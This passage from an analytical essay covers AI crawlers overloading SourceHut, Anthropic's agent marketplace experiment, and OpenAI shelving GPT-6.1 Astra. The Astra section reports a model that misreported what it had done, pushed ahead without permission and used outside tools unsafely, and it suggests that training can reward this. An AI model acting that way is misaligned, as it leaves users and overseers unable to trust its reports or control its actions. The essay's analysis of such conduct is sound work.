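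These crawlers ignored robots.txt, the file where a website customarily lists pages that crawlers should leave alone. They requested every page they could find, including ones that are demanding for the server to produce, such as the history of who last changed each line of a file. The requests came from tens of thousands of internet addresses, mostly residential, and no address made more than one request in any period that SourceHut measured, so blocking an address after its request was useless. On a forum for Linux developers, Ryabitsev-Prime confirmed that DeVault wasn't "making it up" and reported spending much of the time on the same problem.

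In another post, Ryabitsev-Prime compared overscraping to overfishing and overgrazing. The comparison is partly right, since overuse can take a server down for every crawler. But a fishing fleet depends on the fish it depletes, while an AI company loses very little when one small website goes down. Most of the harm falls on outsiders, in this case SourceHut and its users, so an agreement among the crawlers' owners might not have protected them.

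DeVault also gives an example that involves no competition. Two years earlier, a Google service for the Go programming language had been constantly copying terabytes of code from SourceHut. DeVault blames this partly on a failure to coordinate work between copies of the service. The copies all had the same owner and goal, but Google had little reason to fix the waste because someone else was paying for it.

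DeVault names no company behind the AI crawlers, whose disguises make their operators hard to identify. The crawlers were probably simple programs with no view about fairness. People decided what the crawlers would fetch and whether they would obey robots.txt, so the episode is better evidence about AI companies than about AI systems.

SourceHut couldn't get crawlers to hold back voluntarily, so it made crawling harder. *You cannot have our user's data* (DeVault, 2025) reports that SourceHut installed Anubis on parts of its site. This program makes a visitor's browser solve a small puzzle before loading a page. One puzzle hardly delays a person, but solving millions takes a lot of computing power. Like the contracts in CoopEval, this works even on self-interested visitors, as long as they can't get around it.

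### Agents that trade for people

Well-documented cases of AI agents dealing with each other in real use are still rare. One of the best documented is Anthropic's *Project Deal*, a week-long classified-ad market among employees in its San Francisco office. Claude agents represented both the buyers and the sellers of real belongings. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal* reports that the agents searched the listings, made offers and closed 186 deals without human input, for a total of just over $4,000.

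Some employees had an agent based on Opus, Anthropic's larger model, and others had one based on the smaller Haiku. According to VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment*, Opus agents completed about two more deals on average. They got $2.68 more per item as sellers and paid $2.45 less as buyers. Both differences were more than a tenth of the average deal price of about $22. People with the weaker agent did not clearly notice that they were doing worse.

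The market was small and friendly, with 69 participants from the same company, and every agent was a version of Claude. It shows that AI agents can already strike deals that people carry out, and that a more capable agent can take a larger share without open conflict. The Opus agents weren't necessarily less ethical, since each was bargaining for its owner, as a good human agent would. But the people on the losing side couldn't object to a disadvantage they hadn't noticed, and that may be a more realistic worry for the near future than a war between machines.

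Agents from different organisations have also made at least one publicised deal. Осипов (2026) reported in *AI Journey. ИИ-агенты впервые заключили сделку* that Russia's first cross-border deal between two AI agents, one Russian and one Indian, was announced at a conference in Russia in November 2026. A conference announcement is mostly publicity, and a single successful deal doesn't show how often such agents cheat or fail to agree.

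### A model that OpenAI held back

An owner's wishes can't so easily explain the behaviour of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that OpenAI had planned to release in October 2026 but shelved in late September after internal tests. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that the model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks from start to finish without human help. But it was less honest with users than its immediate predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more prone to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, and at times used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (IANS, 2026).

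Here a more capable model was less honest, which counts against the idea that ethics improves with intelligence. The previous upgrade, however, improved behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes that model as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI credits changes in training, including the choice of text and the way it graded the model's work. Capability rose across the three models, but behaviour improved and then got worse, so training seems to have mattered more than intelligence, as it did in Anthropic's experiments with Sonnet 4.

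Neither OpenAI nor its users wanted the model to exceed its instructions or misreport its work, so this misconduct is better evidence about the AI system itself than high petrol prices are. OpenAI may still have encouraged it by accident. If training rewards finished tasks, a model can learn to finish them without stopping to ask, and to describe unfinished work as done.

The restraint, however, was entirely OpenAI's. A company fully caught in Alexander's trap would have released the model anyway. Zeff calls OpenAI's decision rare. That month, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had also joined other industry leaders in calling for slower development, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

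Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra was a limited sacrifice for OpenAI. The company still had new products to sell, having launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two other models only the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). It then released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. An agent that misleads its own users is also a bad product, so OpenAI had some commercial reason to hold it back, just as airlines have a commercial reason to be safe. Holding back a model that served its customers well and harmed only other people would have shown stronger restraint.
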